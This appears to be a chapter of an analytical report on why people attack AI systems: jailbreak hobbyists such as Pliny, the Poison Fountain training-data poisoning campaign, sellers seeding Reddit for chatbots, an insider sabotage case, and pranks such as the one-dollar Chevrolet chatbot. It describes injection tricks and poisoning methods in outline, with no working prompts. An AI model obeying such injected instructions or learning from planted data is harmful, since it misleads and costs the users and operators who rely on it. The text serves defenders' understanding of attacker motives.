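A discovery can also carry its finder's name. Pliny's prompts often include a distinctive line of symbols that others call the Pliny divider. According to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the notes to a 2025 podcast with Pliny, models have absorbed the divider so thoroughly that it appears in WhatsApp messages when nobody asked for it. The notes are promotional and offer no proof, but the mechanism is plausible, since fans post the line widely online and companies train models on text from the web. If so, a hobbyist influenced a learning system's output without using a feedback channel, and perhaps without meaning to.

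The scene has grown since those first interviews. Pliny's group on the chat service Discord started in May 2023 with a handful of Twitter friends who set each other challenges. According to Latent Space, the group has 40,000 members, and a separate group of 28 people, BT6, vets applicants for skill and integrity, so getting in is a mark of standing. Findings about a dozen people who knew each other may not hold for a group of 40,000, where most members can't know one another.

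Reputation and money can overlap as motives. One participant in the 2022–23 interviews said he wanted somebody to hire him to attack models, and Pliny was already doing some paid testing in 2024. But Pliny wanted more than money, and later sat out a $30,000 contest run by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, in a dispute that included a demand for the company to publish the data.

Attacking a language model for fun or reputation doesn't require a victim. The trolls whom Buckels and colleagues studied seemed to enjoy other people's pain, whereas a jailbreaker competes against a company and performs for other hobbyists. Some jailbreakers make a similar distinction themselves. One participant in a study by Inie and colleagues thought that a rude reply in a private chat hurt nobody ("who cares, right?"), but that it was bad to trick a social media bot into insulting strangers, which was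 "trolling people indirectly through a bot". The study did not include a sadism questionnaire, so the contrast with trolls is based on what participants said about themselves.

Attacks made for fun and attacks made for reputation can look the same from outside. In September 2026 somebody published a project on the code-sharing site GitHub that runs "torture" experiments on language models, in the style of the *Saw* horror films. Koebler (2026) reports in *Someone ‘Torturing’ LLMs in a Robot Prison Has Triggered the Dumbest Debate* that people who believe models can suffer begged GitHub to delete it. The person behind the project may have been curious, wanted attention, or enjoyed upsetting those onlookers, and any of these motives would produce the same project and the same angry posts.

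### Who agreed to an interview

Inie and colleagues define the activity as "non-malicious", but their interviews can't show defenders that people who attack language models for fun are harmless. This is partly because they chose the name "LLM red teaming", which only four of the 28 interviewees had used. (Six said "prompt engineering", and others preferred "alchemy" or "spellcasting".) Red-teaming normally means attacking one's own system, or paying or inviting others to, in order to find its failures before an attacker does. A red team works for the defender, so the name already implies an absence of malice. Inie and colleagues also limit the activity to people who share their methods openly, which leaves out anyone who keeps a jailbreak quiet in order to misuse it.

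The recruitment method probably also made people with malicious motives less likely to take part. Well-known posters recommended people they respected, who then had to agree to a recorded video call with researchers. Somebody who used jailbreaks to harass an ex-girlfriend would probably not have been recommended, and would have had reasons to decline. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to anything illegal. One participant talked about wanting to "subjugate" AI systems and later asked the researchers not to put his name to it, so at least one person was thinking about how he would look. Another joined the researchers and helped analyse the interviews. He knew the subject well, but he was judging the motives of a group he belonged to.

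The British survey avoids the bias that comes from participants recommending their friends, but respondents still may not have admitted their motives. Grosse and Ebert listed three reasons for getting round a refusal, none of which was wanting to hurt or upset somebody. A malicious respondent would have had to type that in unprompted, so it is unsurprising that nobody did.

Researchers can also read what hobbyists write to each other. One researcher interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) became interested in the subject after seeing anonymous users discuss how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot, and collected their forum posts. Forum users aren't trying to impress a professor, but they may exaggerate how nasty they are to impress each other.

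"Non-malicious" is probably a fair description of most of the 28. For everyone else, "quasi-malicious", the term used in *F\*ck Around and Find Out* (2025), may be more useful. That workshop paper treats inappropriate and harmful exchanges with chatbots as a way of learning how they work, though it only proposes a study and has no results yet. The term at least covers someone who asks a model for something vile without meaning harm, but leaves behind a method that works just as well for people who do mean harm.

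### When other people copy the trick

One participant told Inie and colleagues about a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories. He noticed that it was easy to attack and, without trying it himself, told the people who had shown him the site how to do it. They tried it, and the site began to produce pictures of people being beheaded.

Copying an attack takes much less skill than discovering one, as with Tay's "repeat after me" command. Until OpenAI blocked Pliny's GPT-4o jailbreak, users only had to copy and paste it. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, told Fortune early on that most of what she saw was "playful hacker behavior", in a tradition dating back to the people who tricked telephone networks in the 1950s. But she warned that others could put the same methods to worse uses.

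Criminals do use jailbreaks. A Russian-speaking hacker called Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*. Antipov (2026) reports in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* that other criminals then began testing and spreading the method. In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd describes Kriminal, a subscription service that resells jailbroken access to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company.

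These cases show that criminals share and sell tricks, but not that they got them from hobbyists. Criminals also have alternatives. The security company Sophos found an uncensored AI service called Luciferus for sale on a hacking forum, and *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) presents it as a substitute for jailbreaking. Hobbyists may therefore matter less to organised crime than to other pranksters, who have no budget and want something that works right away.

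The hobbyists argue that publicity gets weaknesses fixed. When VentureBeat asked about faked images of Taylor Swift, Pliny replied that responsible attacks were the best chance of finding flaws "before they get out of hand", and asked whether the user, the company or the model was to blame for such a picture. Inie and colleagues partly agree, because many of the tricks they saw stopped working, in part because the community was so open about them. Only one participant mentioned a complaint about this openness, from somebody who thought he was turning jailbreaking into "a new passion".

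A jailbreak can have large consequences whatever its finder intended. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic that it knew of a jailbreak for the company's new model, Fable 5, and restricted who could use that model and another, Mythos 5. *Anthropic Pulls Claude Fable and Mythos AI Models After Feds Claim Jailbreak* (Reed, 2026) reports that Anthropic could comply only by shutting both down, though it disagreed that the jailbreak justified this. A hobbyist who wants to beat a big company now has an example of one jailbreak taking two products off the market.

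The argument for publicizing attacks is also weaker for a learning system than for an ordinary chatbot. People who copy a published trick can use it to plant false material, and blocking the trick does not remove what they have already planted.

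## Telling pranks from protest, fraud and revenge

An operator who discovers planted material usually has the text, a few account names and some timestamps, but nobody to question. Even people who explain themselves tend to claim the motive that makes them look best, as the hackers did. The operator therefore has to judge the motive from what the attacker left behind. A prankster, a protester, a seller and someone with a grudge might all plant the same false sentence, but they usually behave differently before and after planting it.

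### Five clues

The table shows what to expect from each motive. These are expectations based on what each kind of attacker wants, not measured frequencies.

| Clue | Prank | Protest | Profit | Grudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker plants | Something absurd or shocking | Errors that make the system worse | Praise for a product | Damage to one person's or team's work |
| Who gains if people believe it | Nobody | Nobody directly, but the AI company loses | The seller | Nobody directly, but the target loses |
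| Whether the attacker advertises | Shows off the result | Announces the campaign but hides the material | Hides everything | Usually hides everything |
| How the attacker organises | A loose crowd, often after an open call | Shared tools and instructions | Several accounts that pretend to be independent | Usually alone |
| What happens when attention stops | Usually fades | Continues | Continues while it pays | Continues until the attacker is satisfied or caught |

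The content is the easiest clue to check, but it can mislead. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology reporter who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. The page ranked the reporter first, based on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist, and leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours. The reporter was testing the chatbots and wrote about the result. But the page reads like a prank, and asking who gains suggests self-promotion, since the author won.

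When the planted text names a product, a beneficiary is strong evidence that the motive was profit, although a prankster could praise a company's product to get the company banned for spamming. The operator learns much less from the lack of a beneficiary, because pranks, protests and grudges often have none.

Pranks differ from advertising in whom the attacker hides from and for how long. Pranksters keep quiet until the trick works and then post a screenshot, whereas a seller loses by ever telling readers who wrote the post. But people sometimes boast about things they did not do, and an operator who finds no boasting may not have found the right forum.

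It is hard to tell from account names how organised a group is, since one person can run fifty accounts. A public call followed by a burst of new accounts suggests a raid, but protesters make public calls too. Pranks can also be well organised. Somebody posted working instructions for abusing Tay five minutes after the discovery of "repeat after me".

The last clue is the only one an operator can test by experiment. The operator could hide the results of an attack from the public in half of the affected threads, chosen at random, and compare how many accounts return to each half. If far fewer return where the results are hidden, the attackers probably wanted an audience. The test can't identify a motive by itself, because a seller also leaves once chatbots stop picking up the posts, and a person with a grudge may leave because they have already done enough harm. Microsoft withdrew Tay after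 16 hours, so nobody knows whether the 4chan users would have lost interest.

An operator can combine the clues by working in odds. Suppose a forum's moderators have dealt with four pranks for every hidden advertisement, and product links are ten times as common in the advertisements as in the pranks. For a new post with a product link,

odds of an advertisement = (1/4) × 10 = 2.5,

or about 71% if those are the only two possibilities. Each further clue multiplies the odds again, provided that it adds something new. An open call on 4chan is evidence of both advertising and organisation, and an operator who counts it twice will be too confident. The ratios have to come from the operator's own past cases, so on a new system they will be little better than guesses.

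### Poison Fountain

The people behind Poison Fountain have stated their aim openly. Their service, launched publicly in January 2026, generates text and computer code with deliberate mistakes. Website owners hide links to it in their pages so that programs collecting text for AI training will pick up the faulty material. On the project's website, the group calls machine intelligence "a threat to the human species" and writes that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, also quotes an insider who thinks it is too late to stop a technology that has spread worldwide, and that "what's left is weapons". The insider says the members work for major American AI companies.

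Anyone can state a noble aim, but most of the other clues fit this one. The campaign is public, and only the planted material is hidden. That material isn't very funny. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces some of it, including a program with two of its branches swapped and a dull report of a rain-delayed baseball game involving a team that doesn't exist. A prankster would want somebody to notice the mistakes, but these are more useful if nobody does.

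The organisation is less like a mass movement than the publicity suggests. Zhang and colleagues found that the service's developer had created its forum on Reddit and written 53.6% of the posts whose author they could identify. Between February and June 2026 the developer announced 11 new versions, which took effect without any action by website owners. This persistence fits a sincere protest, but someone merely proud of a clever program might also keep improving it.

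Deciding that Poison Fountain is a protest doesn't make it harmless. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes data poisoning as both an act of protest and a security concern, and the two descriptions are compatible. If the poison works, the people who get the faulty code will mostly be ordinary users. (Whether it survives the cleaning that AI companies do is a separate question.)

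### Sellers on Reddit

Some companies try to manipulate chatbots for profit. The forum r/biohackers is for people who experiment with supplements and drugs to improve their health. In 2026, its moderators announced that companies selling hormone replacement therapy and peptides (short chains of the building blocks of protein) had been secretly posting there. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the companies wanted chatbots to collect the posts and repeat them in their answers.

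The second clue is the most useful here, because the companies gain if readers believe the posts. The concealment also fits, because a company's advertisement looks like a customer's experience to a reader, and perhaps to a chatbot, when the company hides its role.

The clues are much weaker for a single post. A real customer who is pleased with a peptide may write what the company would have written, and moderators can't see whether anyone paid for the post. They would need a pattern, such as several new accounts recommending one supplier in similar words. "Fraud" may also be too strong a word for some of this. The companies deceive readers about who is speaking, but whether that is fraud depends on what they claim about the product and on the law.

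The moderators banned all new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy so that they didn't have to decide who was a seller. The ban also stops honest members from discussing either subject.

### An intern at ByteDance

Insiders are often in the best position to act on a grudge. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with the training of AI models. The company said he had tampered with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were shared out (TechNode, 2024). It sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. ByteDance rejected online rumours that the incident had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost millions of dollars (TechNode, 2024).

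Tian said on a podcast in October 2026 that another intern had been stopping colleagues' programs and that the managers had done nothing about it. He said he responded by having GPT write a program to stop or stall that intern's jobs, which he used about five times in ten days. He called this simple justice and said he had never been short of processors himself (凤凰网科技, *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*, 2026). He had already described it to Bloomberg as a "vigilante act" to free computing power for other researchers (凤凰网科技, *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？*, 2026).

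People who had worked on the affected projects then circulated a very different account, which three of them backed under their own names. They allege that Tian disrupted two projects over about four months. They say that on 30 July 2024 they found altered code on a machine that only Tian and its owner had logged into, and that the next day they found many suspicious files in his personal folder. They also say that he attended the meetings where the team tried to work out what was going wrong.

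虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) compares this account with Tian's explanation and finds two problems. The first project affected used fewer than 100 processors, at a time when nobody was monopolising them. Much of the code the colleagues describe would also have made training fail in ways that resembled faulty hardware, which wastes processors instead of freeing them.

This is a sensible way to test a stated motive, because it compares the traces with what the person would have done if the explanation were true. But the article also notes that the technical allegations come from one side and that Tian had not publicly answered them. Even if every allegation is correct, the traces are evidence against Tian's explanation but don't establish another motive. Someone acting out of resentment, rivalry or enjoyment of his colleagues' confusion could have left the same files.

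The legal case hasn't settled the matter. A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the claim for 8 million. ByteDance has appealed.

A complete record of an attack can still leave the motive unclear. 新浪网's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes an engineer surnamed Wang who logged into a group of servers that his department no longer had permission to use. After failing to find his department's folder, he opened the AI games department's folder, typed a command to delete everything in it, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours and affected about 89 terabytes, including models and their training data. Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison. The article gives the sequence of commands but no reason for them. Spite, temper and extraordinary carelessness all seem possible, so an operator with a similar record should list the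 motive as unknown.

### Are protesters just trolls?

Zhang and colleagues used Reddit to test something close to the idea that the people who sabotage training data are the same people who insult strangers online. They collected 931,640 posts written between November 2022 and June 2026 from 25 subreddits (Reddit's forums). Twenty-one of the subreddits exist to oppose AI, support it or argue about it, and the other four discuss AI in general.

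The researchers used a language model to identify 3,312 "anti-AI actions". An action here is a post that proposes, announces, asks about or seriously discusses a particular way of resisting AI, so it doesn't prove that anyone used that method. Of the 1,678 actions in the polarised subreddits, 55.8% targeted web scraping or training data. Most of those concerned image cloaking, in which artists slightly alter their pictures to try to stop a model from learning from them properly.

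Only 151 of the 3,312 actions (4.6%) involved data poisoning, and 59 of those came from Poison Fountain's own subreddit. The share would be higher if it included all uses of Nightshade, a popular tool that corrupts what image models learn, which the study mostly counts as cloaking. But the search missed most actions that don't name a tool, such as opting out of training, so poisoning's true share of all anti-AI activity could be even smaller. Either way, people in these forums talk much more about protecting pictures than about planting false text.

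The researchers classed 30.0% of posts in the polarised subreddits as toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion, compared with 4.4% in the general subreddits. Toxic posts were about equally common on both sides, at 35.6% in the pro-AI subreddits and 29.1% in the anti-AI ones, and the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared whole subreddits.

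People who post anti-AI actions are less likely to post toxic content than others who post as much and have the same main subreddit. In the unadjusted figures, they look like trolls. Of the 2,464 people who posted such actions, 27.4% had also posted something toxic, compared with 11.4% of all 175,246 authors, and their odds of having done so were about three times as high as other people's. But they also post a lot more, which gives them more chances to be rude. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this, the odds were only 1.41 times as high. When they also adjusted for each person's main subreddit, the ratio fell to 0.69.

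These people are not among the nastiest in their own forums, whereas we would expect them to be if their protest were just trolling. That is good evidence against treating them all as trolls, but it doesn't show that none of them are. A prankster can be polite, and someone explaining a program's settings has little reason to insult anyone. People also choose their subreddits, so controlling for subreddit hides any tendency of protesters to gather in abusive ones. Many of the 2,464 people were only discussing software that detects AI-written text, often in connection with schoolwork, and are hardly protesters. Because so few of the actions involved poisoning, we can learn little from the result about the people who run poisoning services.

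### When a joke is also a protest

Some attacks have more than one motive. Gawker's staff probably enjoyed making Coca-Cola publish *Mein Kampf* and may also have wanted to show that its automated advertising campaign was foolish. A website owner may install Poison Fountain out of fear for humanity and still laugh at the thought of an engineer puzzling over the imaginary baseball team.

Outsiders often can't tell sincere posts from jokes. Zhang and colleagues dropped the subreddit r/isthisaicirclejerk from their study because its posts were mostly pictures and videos. The titles did not show whether the posters were joking.

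An attacker can have more than one motive, and the operator should plan for the one that would keep the attacker going if the others disappeared. Someone who is angry about AI and also enjoys the joke will probably come back after the joke has gone stale, so the operator should plan for the anger. Motives can also differ within a campaign. The developer of a poisoning tool may be completely serious while many of the people cheering in the comments are there to be entertained, so the operator should judge them separately.

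### What a wrong label costs

Operators who mistake critics for trolls will ignore or ban them and miss whatever was true in their complaints. Automatic filters can make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues compared their language model's labels with human ones and found that the model had wrongly marked 32 of 654 harmless posts (about 5%) as toxic. Thirteen of the 32 were strongly worded criticisms of AI products or companies, so the errors fell heavily on angry customers, who may be the people a company most needs to hear from.

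Some moderators ban people without looking at what they wrote. In 2023 the moderators of one anti-AI subreddit said they were banning pro-AI users by hand because the bots that normally did it were down. A company that used the same method on its critics would exclude many people who had never attacked anything. It might also create the grudge it was worried about, since people in the money experiments destroyed more of each other's earnings after being treated unfairly. Zhang and colleagues recommend that platforms separate criticism of AI from attacks on people, which a filter that only detects rude words can't do.

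The opposite mistake is to treat fraud as a prank. An operator who thinks strange posts about peptides are a joke may leave them up and wait for the posters to lose interest. But a seller has no reason to stop, because each day the posts stay up is another day a chatbot may repeat them to someone deciding what to inject. The operator may also delete the accounts without keeping the records that could link them to a company.

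Even an operator who identifies the motive correctly cannot tell from it how much harm to expect. The rabies hoax was a joke, but a reader who believed the false medical information could still have come to harm. The operator can remove dangerous material at once and investigate the motive afterwards to decide whether to answer a complaint, pursue a company or deny a prankster an audience.

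## Predicting attacks from motive, and the case for ignoring motive

An operator who finds planted material can infer a likely motive from the traces. To prepare for the next attack, the operator has to use people's motives to predict what they will do. Rational-choice theory, a standard tool for such predictions in economics and criminology, assumes that people choose the available action they expect to suit them best.

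### Rational vandals

Champion (2020), in *Characterizing Online Vandalism*, applied the theory to Wikipedia. Her model gives each act an expected value,

E(a) = Σ p(O) · U(O).

Here a is the act, O is one of its possible outcomes, p(O) is the chance of that outcome, and U(O) is how much the person would like it, with negative values for outcomes they would dislike. The person multiplies p(O) by U(O) for each outcome, adds up the results, and compares the total with the totals for other acts, such as reading the article, improving it or closing the page.

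Champion uses a broad version of the theory, in which a laugh or a friend's approval counts as a benefit and people often decide with poor information. They don't have to calculate anything, as long as they can consistently say which of two options they prefer. Under this version, even someone who adds "whoop whoop big man tings" to the article on social media, as one person in the paper did, can count as rational.

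Champion took 1,100 Wikipedia edits from four groups. Users of Tor, a network that hides where a person is connecting from, made 500 of them. People without accounts, people making their first edit from a new account, and people with accounts who had edited before made 200 each. Champion matched these 600 edits to the Tor edits by month. Wikipedia forbids editing through Tor, but its block worked badly between about 2008 and 2013, when most of the Tor edits got through.

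She counted an edit as vandalism if it damaged the article, did not look like a sincere attempt to improve it, and was not part of a running dispute between editors. The experienced editors committed only two such acts, too few to analyse further. The other three groups committed 141, which she sorted by type.

| Group | Vandalism as a share of edits | Jokes and greetings | Large-scale changes | Attacks on Wikipedia itself |
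|---|---|---|---|---|
| No account | 24% | 55% | 4% | 0% |
| New account | 15% | 57% | 0% | 3% |
| Tor | 13% | 19% | 14% | 17% |
| Experienced | 1% | – | – | – |

(The last three columns give shares of each group's vandalism. An act could belong to several types or to one not shown here.)

Champion predicted that people who had gone to more effort to edit would vandalise less, and the rates support this. Experienced editors had a vandalism rate of 1%, but this is little evidence about effort, because they were people who liked Wikipedia enough to come back and whom the administrators had not thrown out. The differences between the other groups remained statistically significant when she excluded them. The gap between 24% for people without an account and 15% for those with a new one is more informative. It still doesn't show that compulsory accounts would have prevented the extra vandalism,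 since some vandals may have edited without an account only because they could. Champion warns that making people spend more time on an edit may not be enough to change the amount or kind of vandalism.

She predicted that the people who are hardest to trace would commit the vandalism most likely to get them into trouble. This was only partly right. Tor users made more large-scale changes and fewer friendly jokes than the others. They also deleted more text, planted more false information and attacked more people, but those differences could have been due to chance. Tor users did not have the highest rate of vandalism, which counts against the popular idea that anonymity by itself makes people behave badly.

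The prediction about exclusion did better. Champion expected people whom Wikipedia shuts out to strike back at it, and 17% of the Tor users' vandalism was of this kind. One Tor user's edit to a page made an automated program for blocking Tor users malfunction for more than six months. But the block may not have caused the anger. People whom administrators had already banned had a good reason to use Tor, so Tor may have attracted users who were already angry.

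One person did all the sorting, and no vandal explained a choice to her. The theory can also be made to fit any behaviour. If someone spends all night on a joke, we can always say that the joke must have been worth a night to them. An operator can use the theory to predict attacks only by deciding in advance what the attackers value. In *Are Vandals Rational?*, Champion suggests that such predictions could be useful because a change to a site may alter the type of vandalism it gets as well as the amount.

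### What people who want laughs will do

For a single prank, the sum reduces to

E = p · U − c,

where p is the chance of a result worth showing to other people, U is the value of showing it, and c is the time and trouble, which the prankster spends whether or not the prank works. The same formula fits an attacker who wants money, but U then stands for income. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes such attackers as trying to get as much money as possible from each flaw they exploit. It also notes that many early attacks on the internet had other motives, as in 1996, when hackers changed the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice".

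Pranksters should prefer famous targets, because U depends on how many people will get the joke. Most people would understand a screenshot of a national restaurant chain embarrassing itself, but a joke about a regional pump supplier needs explaining. Someone selling peptides doesn't need a famous target, and would do best to post fake reviews on a page that chatbots read and moderators neglect.

Pranksters also need a result that comes quickly and is easy to quote. A thousand false ratings that made a chatbot slightly more likely to recommend one brand would please the brand's owner but give a prankster nothing to post.

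Once somebody publishes a trick that works, p goes up for everyone who reads about it, and c falls to the effort of pasting a sentence. Attempts should therefore come in a burst, mostly of copies, and then fade as the repeated joke gets fewer laughs. A fraudster, who has to stay hidden, gains nothing from such a burst. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025) describes spammers and similar attackers as weighing what they gain against what it takes to avoid detection. Some of them attack less intensely because they would lose so much if caught. Fraud should therefore look more like a steady trickle than a burst.

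Most pranksters are likely to give up easily because a laugh is a small reward. This fits the hobbyist jailbreakers, most of whom spent no more than an afternoon on an attempt. A fraudster who loses nine accounts out of ten will carry on if the tenth makes enough money to cover the cost of all ten.

Some people will try harder against a good defence because they value beating it more. Pliny the Prompter called a new jailbreak a personal victory, and Champion cites focus groups in which Wikipedia editors guessed that some vandals were proud of defeating the site's defences. In the model, a stronger defence lowers p and raises c, which drives casual pranksters away, but it also raises U for the few who enjoy the contest. An operator may then see attackers who are fewer but harder to stop. A fraudster, by contrast, should respond to a stronger defence by looking for an easier target, because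 the money is worth the same however hard it was to get.

### Why a delay can stop a prank but not a fraud

Suppose a chatbot starts using the public's corrections within minutes. A prankster thinks that a silly correction has a 30% chance of producing an answer worth sharing, values that answer at 10, and puts the trouble of submitting it at 1. (The units are arbitrary and all the numbers are invented.) The prank is worth

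E = 0.30 × 10 − 1 = 2.

The operator then decides to hold every correction for a week before the chatbot can use it. By that time most pranksters have forgotten to check, or the joke has gone stale, so the chance of a shareable result falls to 2%:

E = 0.02 × 10 − 1 = −0.8.

The prank is now worth less than doing nothing. With these values, it stops being worthwhile once the chance of success falls below 10% (c divided by U).

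Now give a fraudster the same starting numbers, so that the false correction recommends a product and is also worth 2. The recommendation earns money whether or not the fraudster is watching when it appears, so its chance of success stays at 30%. The delay only makes the money arrive a week later, which might reduce its value from 10 to 9.9:

E = 0.30 × 9.9 − 1 = 1.97.

The fraudster has lost almost nothing by waiting. The operator can hinder the fraud more by having someone check the corrections during that week, which would lower the 30%.

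The delay can also fail against pranksters, some of whom will return if the prank becomes easier or more rewarding. If someone posts a ready-made correction that others can paste in, the trouble might fall from 1 to 0.1, which gives the prank a net value of 0.1 even with the delay. If beating the delay becomes a well-known challenge and success is worth 60 instead of 10, the net value is 0.2.

A delay also works only where the operator can postpone a contribution's effect, as with ratings and corrections. A drive-through restaurant has to answer its customers immediately. The best-known pranks on company chatbots happened within a single conversation, so they can be used to test the other predictions but not this one.

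### The one-dollar Chevrolet

In December 2023, Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at electric cars on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. He noticed that its chatbot ran on ChatGPT and asked it to write some code, which it did. He posted screenshots on Mastodon, and hours later somebody copied them to X, where they went viral, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023).

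Gizmodo Australia reports that many more people then tried to exploit the chatbot. One of them, Chris Bakke, told it to end every reply by saying that the reply was "a legally binding offer" with "no takesies backsies". He then offered a dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, which had a starting list price of $58,195, and the chatbot accepted. Bakke's post got more than 20 million views, according to Colombia One. VentureBeat reports similar incidents at other dealerships that used the same software.

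The sequence closely fits the predictions about bursts and copying. Fullpath, the company that made the chatbot, learned of the prank the day after White's first question, through an automatic alert about unusual traffic. Journalists joined in too. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes a failed attempt to repeat the trick with another make of car. The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot* reports that a different Chevrolet dealer's chatbot also refused when a reporter asked for a one-dollar Blazer.

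The case fits the prediction about patience less well. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, told Business Insider that the logs showed people "were at it for hours". If the same people kept trying for hours, they were more persistent than the model predicts for casual pranksters, or they enjoyed the resistance. But the article gives no figure for how long any one person stayed, and hundreds of visitors who each spent five minutes would also fill hours of logs.

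In *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Horwitz (2023) counted 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things and wrote that 99% failed. Fullpath told The Autopian that it had stopped every attempt, apparently counting only attempts to get at dealers' data or cause other serious breaches. These figures come from a company defending its product, but Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused.

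A success rate of 1% looks too low to attract anyone. With the invented values above, an attempt would be worth 0.01 × 10 − 1 = −0.9. But typing one more message takes seconds, and people don't stop after one. If each message independently had a 1% chance, somebody who sent 30 would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

That is close to the 30% in the worked example. A chatbot whose operator reports that it refuses 99% of silly requests may therefore still be attractive to attack, especially when one success can reach 20 million people.

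Fullpath shut down the Watsonville chatbot and released an update that automatically banned people who behaved like pranksters. As with Tay, because of the shutdown, we can't tell how quickly the crowd would have got bored. Some visitors may not have been joking, since The Autopian mentions people who hoped to use ChatGPT for free.

### Eighteen thousand cups of water

In 2025 a customer at a Taco Bell drive-through asked the restaurant's voice AI for 18,000 cups of water. The company was using the system at more than 500 restaurants, and the BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* reports that comical videos of its mistakes had been viewed millions of times. The most popular clip in that article, with over 21.5 million views, showed the system making a mistake without being pranked. It repeatedly asked a man who had ordered a Mountain Dew what he wanted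 to drink.

The water order is an almost perfect prank by the model's criteria. It mocked a famous company, took one sentence, worked immediately, and is easy to retell. Cybernews' *Taco Bell AI drive-thru rollout stalls after trolls order 18,000 water cups* (2025) describes the customer as a troll who exposed the system's flaws.

The customer may instead have wanted a quick way to speak to a person. The clip was called "How to Bypass AI", and the system passed the order to a human employee almost at once, according to IBTimes UK's *Taco Bell is Using AI to Take Your Order at Drive-thru's*. Taco Bell's response should depend on which explanation is right. Adding the option of speaking to an employee to the menu board would stop customers who order a ridiculous number of waters to reach a person, but it wouldn't discourage those who want a funny video.

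Taco Bell said at the time that it would think more carefully about where to use the system. By July 2026 it had voice AI in more than 890 restaurants across 38 states (Revell, 2026, *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*). Rogelberg (2026), in *Yum! Brands executive pushes back against AI hate*, still says only that the customer "appeared to troll" the restaurant. The prank embarrassed the company but did not stop its expansion of voice AI, roughly as we would expect when an employee is standing by to take over.

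Famous pranks are weak evidence that pranksters prefer famous targets and quotable results. We have heard of these two because they were quotable, and the BBC would not have covered a dull prank on an obscure company. Champion's random sample of edits avoids this problem. It includes an edit by a Tor user who altered the meaning of a long quotation by changing two letters, and the change lasted more than eight months. The user may have done it for private amusement, but an operator relying on the model would have no reason to expect such an edit.

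Wikipedia also shows that vandals can still reach an audience when their edits are quickly removed. After Liverpool beat Manchester City 4–1 away from home, Liverpool fans edited the article on City's stadium to say that Liverpool's manager owned it. Other editors reversed the change before The Guardian published a story about it, but readers still shared the story 4,498 times (The Signpost, 2016). An operator who wants to lower p has to stop the result from appearing in public, because people can keep sharing screenshots after it is deleted.

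### Why some defenders would ignore motive

All of this assumes that an operator should care what attackers want. Someone who works in security might object as follows:

1. Operators can't reliably observe motives.
2. Motives change.
3. Methods spread from people who are joking to people who aren't.
4. A secure system has to withstand the most capable attacker it might face.

Operators should therefore ignore motive and prepare for the worst.

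The Taco Bell order supports the claim that motives are hard to observe, because reporters describe it in different ways even though there is a video of it. *SHERLOC* (2026), a paper on attacks that make small changes to a system's inputs, accepts that a defender may not know an attacker's objective, but still infers what it can about the attacker from the attacks. Different attackers can produce the same attacks, so the paper distinguishes reproducing an attacker's behaviour from recovering the true facts about the attacker. An operator often needs only the behaviour. If people stop sending false corrections when they can't see the results, the operator can hide the results without learning whether those people wanted laughs or applause. But the paper tests its method on linear and polynomial models, which are far simpler than a chatbot, and a crowd of strangers may be harder to model than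 one attacker.

An operator can also predict what a crowd will do without knowing why any one member joined. Fullpath could have expected a rush of visitors as soon as White's screenshots went viral, even though it could not have said what each of them wanted.

Motives also change, sometimes because of what the defender does. A prankster whom a company bans may come back with a grudge, and Champion's finding about exclusion is consistent with that. An operator who ignored motive would miss this risk of banning people. But a forecast based on motive can go out of date, so an operator should not rely on one for anything that takes months to undo. For example, a company that trains a model on unchecked ratings because its users have only ever been playful might discover only after training that some of them now mean harm.

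The claim that methods spread is right, and it has the clearest practical consequence. An operator should fix a flaw as if a criminal will find it next, even if a comedian found it first. What a criminal could do with the flaw depends on what the system is allowed to do. Business Insider notes that the one-dollar offer was not legally binding, so Bakke's trick was useless to a thief. If the dealer had let the chatbot complete sales, the same trick would have been worth about $58,000. But an operator who knows that a trick may spread still doesn't know how many people will try it this weekend.

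The last premise, about the most capable attacker, most needs qualifying. *Security-First AI* (2025) gives the usual worst case, an attacker who knows everything about a model, including its parameters and training data. Security experts can consistently consider an attacker's goals while ignoring motives. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) explains that they describe attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities. A "goal" in this sense is the part of security that the attacker intends to harm, which may be the system's availability, the correctness of its data or the secrecy of its private information. A prankster and a fraudster who plant the same lie therefore have the same goal, even though their motives differ.

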